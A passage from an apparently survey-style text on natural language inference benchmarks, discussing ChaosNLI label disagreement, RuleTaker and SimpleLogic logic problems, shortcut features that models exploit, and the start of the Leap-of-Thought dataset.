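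Verb frequency is connected with entailment because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "whisper" entails "talk", which is the more common word. In WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, the more general verb of a pair is on average about three times as frequent as the specific one. A model that relies on frequency will often be right about inferences from the specific to the general. It will be wrong when the specific verb is the more common one, and on those pairs the models were about as accurate as they had been before training.

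## ChaosNLI and what an entailment score measures

All the scores so far count an answer as correct if it matches the dataset's label. This is a fair measure only if the label is right, and some sentence pairs have no single right label. It may be unclear whether the two sentences describe the same event, or careful readers may understand them differently. A model that has learned how annotators usually settle such cases will score higher without being better at inference.

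### One boat or two

"A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both sentences are about the same boat. If annotators always assumed that two sentences described the same event, unrelated sentences would contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues found that never assuming this is no better, because annotators would then find contradictions only between sweeping general statements, since almost any two particular events could both have happened. Entailment also depends on this kind of assumption. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if the city is New York, but the pair is neutral if the city could be somewhere else.

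Photo captions reduce this problem without removing it. Given the caption "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker can assume that the photo shows only one dog, and can contradict the caption by having the dog do something else. But that assumption comes from how people usually caption photos, and the sentence would still be true if there were a second dog.

### Three readings of the labels

SNLI's instructions asked for sentences that were "definitely" true or false, but didn't define these terms further. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) investigates which definition a model learns from the dataset. It compares three, shown below for a premise *a* and a hypothesis *b*. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

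| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | a → b | a → ¬b | ¬(a → b) ∧ ¬(a → ¬b) |
| Strict conditional | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) | ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b) |
| Existential import | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) | Every other pair |

The material conditional is the "if … then" of elementary logic, which is false only when *a* is true and *b* is false. For a pair to be neutral, a → b and a → ¬b would both have to be false, so *b* would have to be both false and true. This is impossible, so the material conditional is ruled out for NLI because it allows no neutral pairs.

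The strict conditional avoids this because it covers every possible situation. A pair is neutral if *b* is true in some situations where *a* holds and false in others. But an impossible premise holds in no situation, so it both entails and contradicts every hypothesis. The third reading rules out this case by requiring the premise to be possible. Photo captions meet this requirement because the photo shows something that happened.

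SNLI's own pairs therefore can't separate the last two readings, so Blanck and colleagues made new pairs from them. They swapped premises with hypotheses. They also had a language model write a further hypothesis *c* for each SNLI hypothesis *b*, then paired *c* with the original caption *a*. They replaced 75,000 of SNLI's pairs with generated ones and trained a RoBERTa-based model on the resulting dataset. The table shows how the model labelled some of the new pairs when it had correctly labelled the pairs they came from.

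| Known relations | New premise and hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* contradicts *b* | *b*, *a* | 0.4% | 20.1% | 79.5% |
| *a* is neutral towards *b* | *b*, *a* | 12.8% | 78.5% | 8.7% |
| *a* entails *b*, *b* entails *c* | *a*, *c* | 96.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| *a* entails *b*, *b* contradicts *c* | *c*, *a* | 0.1% | 25.5% | 74.3% |

On the strict reading, contradiction works in both directions, so every pair in the first row should still be a contradiction when swapped, but the model labeled only 79.5% of them that way. On the existential reading, a swapped pair becomes neutral if *b* is impossible, so only entailment is ruled out. The model predicted a label other than entailment 99.6% of the time. Blanck and colleagues conclude that the existential reading fits the model better, though they could not fully separate the two.

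This comparison favours the existential reading because that reading allows two of the three labels. The comparison also doesn't explain the neutral answers, since most SNLI hypotheses describe possible scenes, for which both readings predict a contradiction.

Uncertainty about who is being described better explains many of them. Blanck and colleagues read 50 swapped pairs that the model had labelled neutral and 50 it had labelled contradictions. The new premise used a phrase like "the man" and the new hypothesis one like "a man" in 25 of the neutral pairs and eight of the contradictions. For example, SNLI pairs the caption "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" with the contradiction "The man is sleeping". In that order, "the man" refers back to the man inspecting the uniform. In the reverse order, "a man" could easily be someone else. The model's contradiction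 labels seem to depend partly on such hints that the two sentences share a subject.

The high score on chains of entailments is weaker evidence of consistent logic than it looks. The hypothesis *c* is the same whether the premise is *a* or *b*, so a model could give the same label both times by reading *c* alone. A hypothesis-only model scored about 77% on the generated pairs. (This is an F1 score, which combines how many of a label's pairs a model finds with how often it is right when it uses the label.)

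### Disagreement that persists with more raters

People may disagree about whether one sentence follows from another even when both clearly describe the same scene. Majority voting treats such disagreement as noise around one true answer. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this assumption on 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. They asked 50 people per pair to move a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left an average of 39 ratings per pair.

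If the disagreement were noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single curve and a mixture of several curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one, and where the mixture used extra clusters, it usually predicted the held-back ratings better. For example, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

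In a separate experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with whole paragraphs. Long texts are more tiring to judge, which may have added random errors. But the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words, and random errors alone would not produce clusters.

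ChaosNLI measures disagreement on a larger scale. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MNLI development pairs, choosing the pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Workers first had to pass a test on easy pairs, and the researchers kept checking them with hidden pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Carelessness therefore probably explains little of the disagreement.

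The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. In another pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new annotators split 50–50 between entailment and neutral.

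Nie and colleagues tested several models that they had fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI. The models were about 90% accurate on the pairs that annotators agreed on most and about 50% accurate on those they agreed on least. The researchers also collected 100 labels per pair from other people for a sample of 200 pairs from each part of the dataset. The table compares this second group's majority labels with those of the larger RoBERTa.

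| Answers from | SNLI pairs, original label | SNLI pairs, new majority | MNLI pairs, original label | MNLI pairs, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most frequent label | 44.7% | 53.7% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| RoBERTa | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| 100 other people | 77.5% | 94% | 66% | 86% |

RoBERTa matched MNLI's original labels about as often as the second group did, so by the usual measure it had reached human level on these pairs. But the second group matched the new majority far more often than RoBERTa did. Nie and colleagues describe a model's answer on the most divided pairs as little more than a guess at the majority opinion. Across the whole collection, however, the majority opinion is quite predictable, and RoBERTa often failed to predict it.

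### Comparing probabilities with people

Accuracy ignores how confident a model is and how divided people are. Nie and colleagues therefore compared the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For human shares *p* and model probabilities *q*, the first step is to average the two into a midpoint, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2. The divergence is the average of how far each is from this midpoint:

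JSD = ½ Σ p_k log(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log(q_k / m_k)

The sums run over the three labels, and a label with zero probability adds nothing. The parachute pair gives a simple example, with an invented model that strongly favours entailment.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (*p*) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Model (*q*) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Midpoint (*m*) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

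With natural logarithms, the first sum is 0.104 and the second is 0.137, so the divergence is 0.121. ChaosNLI reports the square root of the divergence as a distance, which is 0.347 here. The distance is zero when the distributions are identical and 0.833 when they have no label in common. A less confident model with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 would have a distance of 0.144. Both models choose entailment, the official label, so they have the same accuracy on this pair.

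RoBERTa's average distance from the human labels was 0.221 on the SNLI pairs and 0.311 on the MNLI pairs. Giving every label a probability of one third would have produced distances of 0.383 and 0.302, so RoBERTa did slightly worse on MNLI than equal probabilities would have. The two groups of people were only 0.061 apart on SNLI and 0.070 apart on MNLI. Fine-tuning had rewarded RoBERTa for putting as much probability as possible on one label, even when people were evenly split.

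### From base models to written reasoning

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lost in Inference* that developers of large language models had almost stopped reporting NLI scores, and checked whether the benchmarks were still informative. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and three models from Mistral, all of them base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions.

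With no examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. One example helped a lot, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. A single example can't teach much about inference, so it probably helped mainly by showing the models how to use the labels. The best models reached 80–90% on some of the benchmarks, but none exceeded 70% on the third round of ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool a trained model.

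Madaan and colleagues then inspected 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama got wrong, and found some ambiguity in all of them. One pair has the premise "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". The official label is contradiction, but Llama chose neutral, as did 31 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators. The ambiguity suggests that few of the remaining errors were plain mistakes, but the researchers report no similar count for pairs that Llama got right, and many of those may be ambiguous too.

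The same model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7% on the MNLI pairs and from 64.6% to 67.3% on the SNLI pairs when it was scored against ChaosNLI's new majority labels instead of the originals. Larger models' probabilities were also closer to the human distribution, a pattern Nie and colleagues had not found in 2020. The gap between the models and people was still much larger than the gap between two groups of people.

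Chain-of-thought reasoning has not resolved the contested pairs either. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy after reasoning ranged from 75.0% to 77.8% on ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs and from 60.9% to 68.9% on its MNLI pairs. Five of the seven were more accurate on the MNLI pairs before reasoning.

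These scores are about the same as RoBERTa's in 2020. RoBERTa had the advantage of fine-tuning on more than 900,000 SNLI and MNLI pairs, from which it learned how annotators tend to label them. On contested pairs, this training seems to help about as much as the newer models' greater general ability.

Chen and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the model reading it accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence from human labels. The reasoning mostly determined which label got the highest probability and had little influence on how the model spread the rest.

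Some researchers now treat annotator disagreement as something to learn from. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a method for training language models with ambiguous labels, uses the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting the ambiguity itself.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Small models now do well on SNLI without special training. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, scores 90.8% in its instruction-trained version and 54.5% in its base version. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes NLI as saturated in ordinary language but not in mathematical text.

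MNLI scores vary more, partly because of the prompt. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five open models with three to nine billion parameters, using zero to 15 examples.

| Model | Best accuracy on MNLI | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.9% | 15 |
| Phi-4-mini | 80.7% | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 1, labelled entailment |
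| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.4% | 1, labelled entailment |

The older fine-tuned models DeBERTa and T5 scored 91.1% and 92.2%, at least ten points more than the best of these small models.

The effect of a single example in the prompt shows how much a score can depend on how a model uses the labels. Llama 3.1 gave the labels in almost exactly their true proportions after seeing one entailment example. When it saw one neutral example instead, about 30% of its answers would have had to change to match those proportions. Phi-4-mini gave nearly every pair the same label after one example, yet almost tied for first place when given 15 examples. Neither model's ability to infer could have changed much between prompts.

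ANLI is still harder. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models with up to 30 billion parameters on its third round. The models' F1 scores ranged from 45.5 to 61.5 without examples, and the best result with examples was 66.8, from Gemma 3 27B. RoBERTa had scored 44.4% after training on ANLI, barely more than a model given only the hypotheses. The best newer models did better than RoBERTa without examples, so they probably rely less on patterns in how ANLI's writers worded the hypotheses, unless their pretraining data included ANLI.

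Fine-tuning a small model on SNLI still doesn't prepare it for ANLI. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that represents each text as a graph of simple statements. After training on SNLI, the model scored 89.7% on SNLI but no better than chance on ANLI. Training on ANLI raised its score on ANLI's third round to 44.9% and lowered its SNLI score to 78.2%.

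All these results come from open models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the scores in the 60s on ANLI don't show a limit on what language models can do. SNLI and MNLI have much less room for improvement, and some of what remains is due to disputed labels.

### What one more point means

MNLI's development set has 9,815 pairs, so one percentage point is about 98 pairs. At 90% accuracy the standard error is 0.3 points, so a one-point difference between two models is probably more than luck. But ChaosNLI's annotators overturned the labels of about 508 of these pairs. A model that always gave the answer most people prefer would therefore score only about 95%, even if every label that ChaosNLI did not recheck is correct, and a higher score would require reproducing labels that most people reject. On SNLI, the same model would score about 96%.

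Contested pairs also account for more than half of RoBERTa's errors on the MNLI development set, though they make up only 16% of it. RoBERTa got about 521 of them wrong. Its overall accuracy on MNLI was 90.2%, according to Dikaios and colleagues, which is about 962 errors in total. It was right on about 95% of the other pairs.

A model that gains one point on the uncontested pairs has corrected errors that most readers would recognise, while one that gains the same point on the contested pairs may only have learned to side with three annotators against two. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but separate scores for pairs with high and low agreement could. Even a gain on the uncontested pairs might come from annotation artefacts, so it would need checking with a hypothesis-only baseline and a test such as HANS.

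## RuleTaker and SimpleLogic: training on stated rules

Human annotators disagree about labels, and the sentences they write often contain patterns that hint at the label. Starting in 2020, researchers tried to avoid both issues by having a program generate logic problems and compute the answers. Each problem states all the facts and rules needed to solve it, so a model doesn't have to draw on stored knowledge. Models soon answered 99% of such problems correctly, including some that needed longer chains of inference than any in their training data. But in 2022 another group found that a model could be nearly perfect on one set of generated problems and do little better than guessing on another set that follows the same logical rules.

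### How RuleTaker's problems work

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, wrote a program that generates a theory in formal logic with up to 16 facts and nine rules. The program applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows, chooses statements to ask about, and turns everything into English with templates. The resulting dataset is known as RuleTaker, after the name they gave the trained models.

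In one problem, the facts include "Bob is big" and "Bob is round". Three of the rules are:

- Big people are rough.
- All rough people are green.
- If someone is young and round then they are kind.

The model must say whether "Bob is green" is true. Bob is big, so he is rough, and because he is rough, he is green. This reasoning takes two steps, so the question has a *proof depth* of two. A question about a stated fact has a depth of zero.

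"Bob is kind" has no proof, because nothing in the problem makes Bob young. In NLI the answer would be neutral, but RuleTaker has only two answers, true and false. It follows the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that can't be proved is false. This can give odd results. If the only information is a rule that a car without petrol doesn't work, the correct answer in RuleTaker is that the car doesn't work, because there is no proof that it has petrol.

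### Deeper problems and new wording

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa on five versions of the dataset with different maximum depths, then tested every model on questions up to depth five. Half of the answers are true, so guessing gives 50% accuracy overall.

| Greatest depth in training | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 57.9% | 34.3% | 20.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
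| 1 | 100% | 99.0% | 36.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

RoBERTa answered nearly all the depth-five questions correctly after training up to depth three, but not after training only up to depth two. A model trained only on questions about stated facts scored very low on deeper questions because it learned to call anything not stated false, and the correct answer to most of those questions is "true".

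To check whether the answers depended on the proofs, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time from problems without negation. When they deleted a sentence that every proof needed, the right answer changed from true to false, but RoBERTa changed its answer only 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, it still called the statement true. RoBERTa was therefore tracking the proofs less closely than would be expected from its 99% accuracy on the original problems.

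Clark and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on rules written by people. One set is a classic puzzle about which birds can fly, and the others describe electrical circuits.

| Hand-written test | Trained on stated facts only | Trained up to depth five |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, first wording | 80.0% | 97.5% |
| Birds, second wording | 80.0% | 100% |
| Circuits, 5 rules | 77.8% | 96.9% |
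| Circuits, 6 rules | 70.0% | 98.3% |
| Circuits, 11 rules | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| Circuits, 12 rules | 91.9% | 76.7% |

The model in the middle column had no training in applying rules, so a model can score 70% to 92% on these tests by calling anything unstated false. The other model did much better on five of the six, which is evidence that it could use unfamiliar rules, but it did worse on the last. Nearly all the failures of the models trained on deeper problems involved a type of question that was very rare in the training data, and Clark and colleagues warned that a problem generator can leave such blind spots.

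The models found paraphrased problems harder. Crowdworkers reworded the facts and rules, so that "Charlie is green" might become a remark about Charlie's green teeth. The model trained on problems up to depth five scored 66.6% on these problems overall and only 26.6% at depth three. A model whose training included other paraphrases scored 98.8%. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the models could reproduce a formal reasoner's answers, and left open whether any of this was reasoning.

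An answer of true or false gives readers little to check. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark, 2020) describes a model that also produces proofs. It generates a conclusion that follows in one step, along with the proof of that step, then adds the conclusion to the facts and repeats. In Bob's case, it would first add "Bob is rough" and then use this to conclude that he is green. The one-step proofs combine into a longer proof, and readers can check each step against the rules. Because the model reaches its conclusions through these steps, the proof shows how it got there, while an explanation generated after the answer might not.

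### A solver built by hand

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the claim that such models learn to reason correctly. They attributed this claim to Clark and colleagues and to Talmor and colleagues, who had used RuleTaker data in Leap-of-Thought.

Their problem class, SimpleLogic, is even simpler than RuleTaker. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. The facts list some adjectives that apply to her. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, such as "If smart and cautious, sad". A problem has up to four times as many rules as adjectives. The question is whether another adjective applies, at depths from zero to six. There is no negation, and the meanings of the words don't matter.

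A model might fail on such problems because its network can't represent a correct solution. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that it performs *forward chaining*, which applies every usable rule, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats. The first layer puts the input into a convenient form, and each later layer performs one round.

In each round, BERT's attention mechanism looks up whether each of a rule's conditions is already known. It gives a number between 0.8 and 1 for a known condition and between 0 and 0.2 for an unknown one. Rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true. If *s* is the sum of the three numbers, the next part of the layer computes the truth value of the rule's conclusion as

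v = 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

When all three conditions are known, *s* is at least 2.4 and *v* is 1. If any is unknown, *s* is at most 2.2 and *v* is 0. The formula therefore turns imprecise lookups into an exact decision, so errors don't build up across layers. The 12 layers of the smaller BERT are enough to solve every SimpleLogic problem up to depth ten.

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the same gap for transformers in general, the family of networks that includes BERT and most current language models. Researchers know much more about what these networks can represent than about what they learn in training.

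### Two ways to sample the same problems

Picking SimpleLogic problems uniformly at random would make a poor dataset. There are so many more ways to combine 120 rules than 20 that over 99.99% of the problems would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods:

- *Rule-Priority* chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then computes which adjectives apply to Alice.
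- *Label-Priority* first decides which adjectives apply, then generates facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

Either method can produce any problem in the class, but some problems are much more likely under one than the other. The researchers trained the smaller BERT on hundreds of thousands of problems from each method ("rules first" and "labels first" in the table). They also trained it on a mixture and tested it on a variant of Label-Priority that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

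| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels first, more proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

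The rules of logic are the same in every row, so a model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on all the tests. BERT did not, so it had learned something else. This failure is more striking than those on HANS, because the training sets covered the whole problem class and no human had written any of the examples.

This also limits what RuleTaker's results show. Its deeper test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, so they could reveal a model that couldn't extend its reasoning to longer chains, but not one that relied on patterns typical of the generator.

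BERT may still have learned some inference. After rules-first training, it was 99.3% accurate on labels-first problems at depth two, so it may have learned to chain a step or two properly and to rely on other clues for longer proofs. Labels-first training seems to have taught it less, since it was then only 66.9% accurate on rules-first problems at depth one.

### Why the number of rules gives away the answer

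Zhang and colleagues call any simple measurement that correlates with the answer a *statistical feature*. One example is the number of rules. Suppose the facts are B and C, and there are three rules:

- If A and B, then D.
- If B, then E.
- If B and C, then F.

B, C, E and F can be proved, but A and D cannot, so the answer to a question about a random letter has a two-thirds chance of being "true". If we add the rule "if C, then A", we can prove A, and then D from A and B, so all six letters can be proved. Adding a rule can create new proofs but never invalidates an old one, a property logicians call *monotonicity*. This property does not hold for RuleTaker's problems with negation, where a new fact can remove the grounds for a conclusion.

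Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have "true" as the answer. Among rules-first problems, the answer is true for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model that only counted rules would often be right. The same tendency exists in labels-first problems, but the relationship between rule count and answer is different, so a guess fitted to one set can be wrong on the other.

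There are many other features. More facts also make a true answer more likely, while rules with more conditions make it less likely because they are harder to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues measured the last effect with a "branching factor", the average number of adjectives per statement, counting both facts and rules. In the example with three rules, it is (1 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 3) / 5, or 2. Features can also combine, and some may be too complex for anyone to think of.

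To find out whether BERT used the number of rules, the researchers made a balanced set of rules-first problems. For every number of rules up to 80, half the answers were true. These are the results at depth six:

| Trained on | Tested on rules first | Tested on balanced rules first | Tested on labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rules first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

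The original model lost 7.2 points on the balanced problems. These problems may be slightly harder, since the model trained on them also scored 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary rules-first problems, but counting would still explain most of the loss. Balancing one feature also raised accuracy on labels-first problems by nearly 11 points, but the remaining gap of more than 25 points suggests that BERT was using other features too.

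### The cost of removing the clues

Balancing by throwing problems away is expensive. Suppose that a share *p* of the problems with some feature have true answers, and *p* is more than half. Keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones leaves a fraction 2(1 − *p*) of the original. To end up with as many problems as before, the researchers must generate *k* times as many:

k = 1 / [2(1 − p)]

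Among the rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so *k* is just over five. Among those that also have a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% are true and *k* is 20. If they also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and *k* is about 56. Each added feature makes the answer more predictable. Balancing the number of rules alone took ten times the usual sampling, and extending the balanced range from 80 rules to 110 would have taken over a hundred times the usual sampling.

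Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing all such features from training data is infeasible, and that learning to reason from data is therefore difficult. In the 2023 version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, they reported that T5 failed in the same way and concluded, more cautiously, that training on datasets "might not be sufficient" for learning to reason.

The caution is justified because the experiments show only what BERT and T5 learned from problems labelled true or false, with no other information. The wider conclusion also assumes that researchers can remove features only by generating problems at random and discarding most of them, although Zhang and colleagues exempted "adversarially constructed" data from their argument. Finally, it assumes that a model has to learn from the answers alone, in which case it is rewarded as much for counting rules as for chaining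 them whenever both give the right answer.

### Matched pairs, proof steps and more layers

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, dropped both assumptions. They trained small models from scratch on rules-first problems and tested them on labels-first ones. As extra help, the input marked each word as a fact, a condition or a conclusion. They made three changes to the training:

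- *Matched pairs.* For each problem they made a near-copy with the opposite answer. To make a false answer true, for example, they added a rule that completed a proof and removed another with the same conclusion, so the number of rules stayed the same.
- *Full view.* Every word of the problem could draw on every other word, as in BERT, instead of only on earlier ones.
- *Proof steps.* The model learned to give a direct answer and, separately, to write out a forward-chaining proof. Neither output could see the other, but the same weights had to produce both.

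Adding the pairs cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02, and only doubled the size of the dataset. The table gives the accuracy of eight-layer models answering without written steps. All the problems have a depth of six or less.

| Changes to the training | Rules first | Labels first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Matched pairs | 55.7% | 58.2% |
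| Proof steps | 92.6% | 66.3% |
| Proof steps and full view | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| All three | 98.4% | 85.7% |

Removing the clues with matched pairs did not, by itself, make the model learn to reason. It could barely solve even the type of problem it was trained on. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the model had depended on the clues to make any progress and had little to learn from without them. The proof steps gave it something else to learn. Once the model had those and the full view, matched pairs raised its accuracy on labels-first problems from 76.9% to 85.1%, averaged over three seeds, with the total number of training problems held constant.

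More layers closed most of the remaining gap. With all three changes, accuracy on labels-first problems was 96.6% with 16 layers, 99.9% with 48 and 100% with 128. Without the proof steps, a model with 32 layers scored only 61.6%, so size alone was not enough.

This is strong evidence that Zhang and colleagues had found a failure of one kind of training rather than a general limit on learning deduction from examples. It also supports part of their argument, because Vompa and Tammet's models did poorly whenever they learned from answers alone. Even the 128-layer model had not learned forward chaining exactly. On labels-first problems at depths of seven to 12, its accuracy fell to 93.2%, even though it had far more layers than the 12 rounds of inference these problems need. Accuracy fell further, to 78.0%, when the problems could also have up to 60 adjectives.

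*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), which cites the SimpleLogic results, argues that this kind of shortfall matters because deduction requires every step to be correct. A model that got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 94% of six-step proofs without a mistake.

### Writing the steps out

A model that writes down each conclusion can use it as a fact in the next step, which turns a deep problem into a series of shallow ones, much as in ProofWriter. Vompa and Tammet tested open language models with about 30 billion parameters on SimpleLogic problems, giving them one example and no further training. Without written steps, the models' accuracy on labels-first problems fell to about 50% from depth two onwards. With written steps, Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem. The prompt explained forward chaining, so the result shows that Qwen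 could follow the procedure but not whether it would have found it unaided. These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may need written steps less.

Training on written steps can also help models generalise. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that transformers trained with chain-of-thought data generalised on artificial reasoning tasks, whereas earlier work had found that they struggled with such combinations. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on problems of at most four steps solved problems with up to 11. According to the paper, this works only with suitable training data. Vompa and Tammet's models had already learned from written proofs, and a standard form of reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve their performance on the other kinds of problem.

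A model's written steps can also follow statistical patterns. When Vompa and Tammet trained an eight-layer model only to write proofs, without matched pairs or the full view, it scored 81.1% on labels-first problems. Adding matched pairs raised this to 94.5%, so the model had apparently been using some of the same clues while writing its steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which a model trained to apply a transformation twice was asked to apply it once. It padded its written reasoning to the usual two-step length and got the answer wrong.

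## Leap-of-Thought: combining stated rules with stored knowledge

RuleTaker and SimpleLogic state every fact that a problem needs, but Leap-of-Thought leaves one out. In the whale's belly button example, Talmor and colleagues gave RoBERTa the rule about mammals, and the model had to supply the fact that a whale is a mammal. After training on about 31,000 generated examples, it answered 88.8% of such questions correctly, compared with 65.2% when it saw only the question. However, a model can get the right answer in several ways, some of which require less than the intended inference.

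### Two skills learned separately

Before building their own dataset, Talmor and colleagues combined two existing ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100,000 examples from RuleTaker, which require only the facts in the input, and 50,000 from Twenty Questions, which are short questions such as "Does an aircraft fly?" with no facts supplied. No training example required the model to use both facts in the input and stored knowledge.

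They then gave the model statements about Chen, who wants to buy an animal of a certain size that isn't a fish. The model had to use its stored knowledge of a particular animal's size and type to judge whether Chen would like to buy it. It was right 91.6% of the time over 24 pairs of animals. The researchers found this exciting but called the procedure "alchemy" because they had little control over what the model learned and little idea of its limits.

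### How the examples are made

The paper uses the term *inference type* for a way in which two or more statements combine. The main one involves *hypernyms*, the broader categories that a thing belongs to. Under this inference type, a property of a category is also a property of everything in it. A program generates the examples as follows:

1. It picks a category fact from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, or from WordNet. Each fact is a triple marked true or false, such as (whale, is a, mammal), true.
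2. It finds a property of the category, such as (mammal, has a, belly button), true.
3. It joins the two to get the hypothesis (whale, has a, belly button), true.
4. It adds four distractors, which are similar statements that don't help to prove the hypothesis.
5. It turns the triples into simple English with hand-written templates and puts the statements in random order.

The input for the whale question then looks like this:

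| Statement | Role | Kept when the link is left implicit? |
|---|---|---|
| A whale is a mammal | Linking fact | No |
| A mammal has a belly button | Rule | Yes |
| A fish does not have a belly button | Distractor: same property, different category | Yes |
| A whale is not a fish | Distractor: same subject, different category | No |
| Some other fact about whales | Distractor: same subject | Yes |
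| Some other statement with "has a" | Distractor: same predicate | Yes |

To make a question whose answer is false, the program starts from the statement about fish. It picks a kind of fish, such as a salmon, and generates the hypothesis that a salmon has a belly button. The statement about fish is now the rule, and the one about mammals is the distractor.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, where Talmor and colleagues presented the work, explained that if the input had no distractor, a model could copy its answer from the only statement about belly buttons without knowing what a whale is. With one statement about mammals and another about fish, the model has to decide which applies. The whale and salmon questions can contain the same two statements and have opposite answers.

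The development and test sets have 1,289 examples each, and none of their subjects or objects appear in the training set. So if a test example is about whales, RoBERTa could not have learned during fine-tuning that whales are mammals.

### Leaving out the link

In half of the training examples, Talmor and colleagues removed both statements about the subject's category, such as that a whale is a mammal and that it isn't a fish. When they skipped this step, the model did well only on questions with every fact stated, and it answered "false" whenever a necessary category fact was missing.

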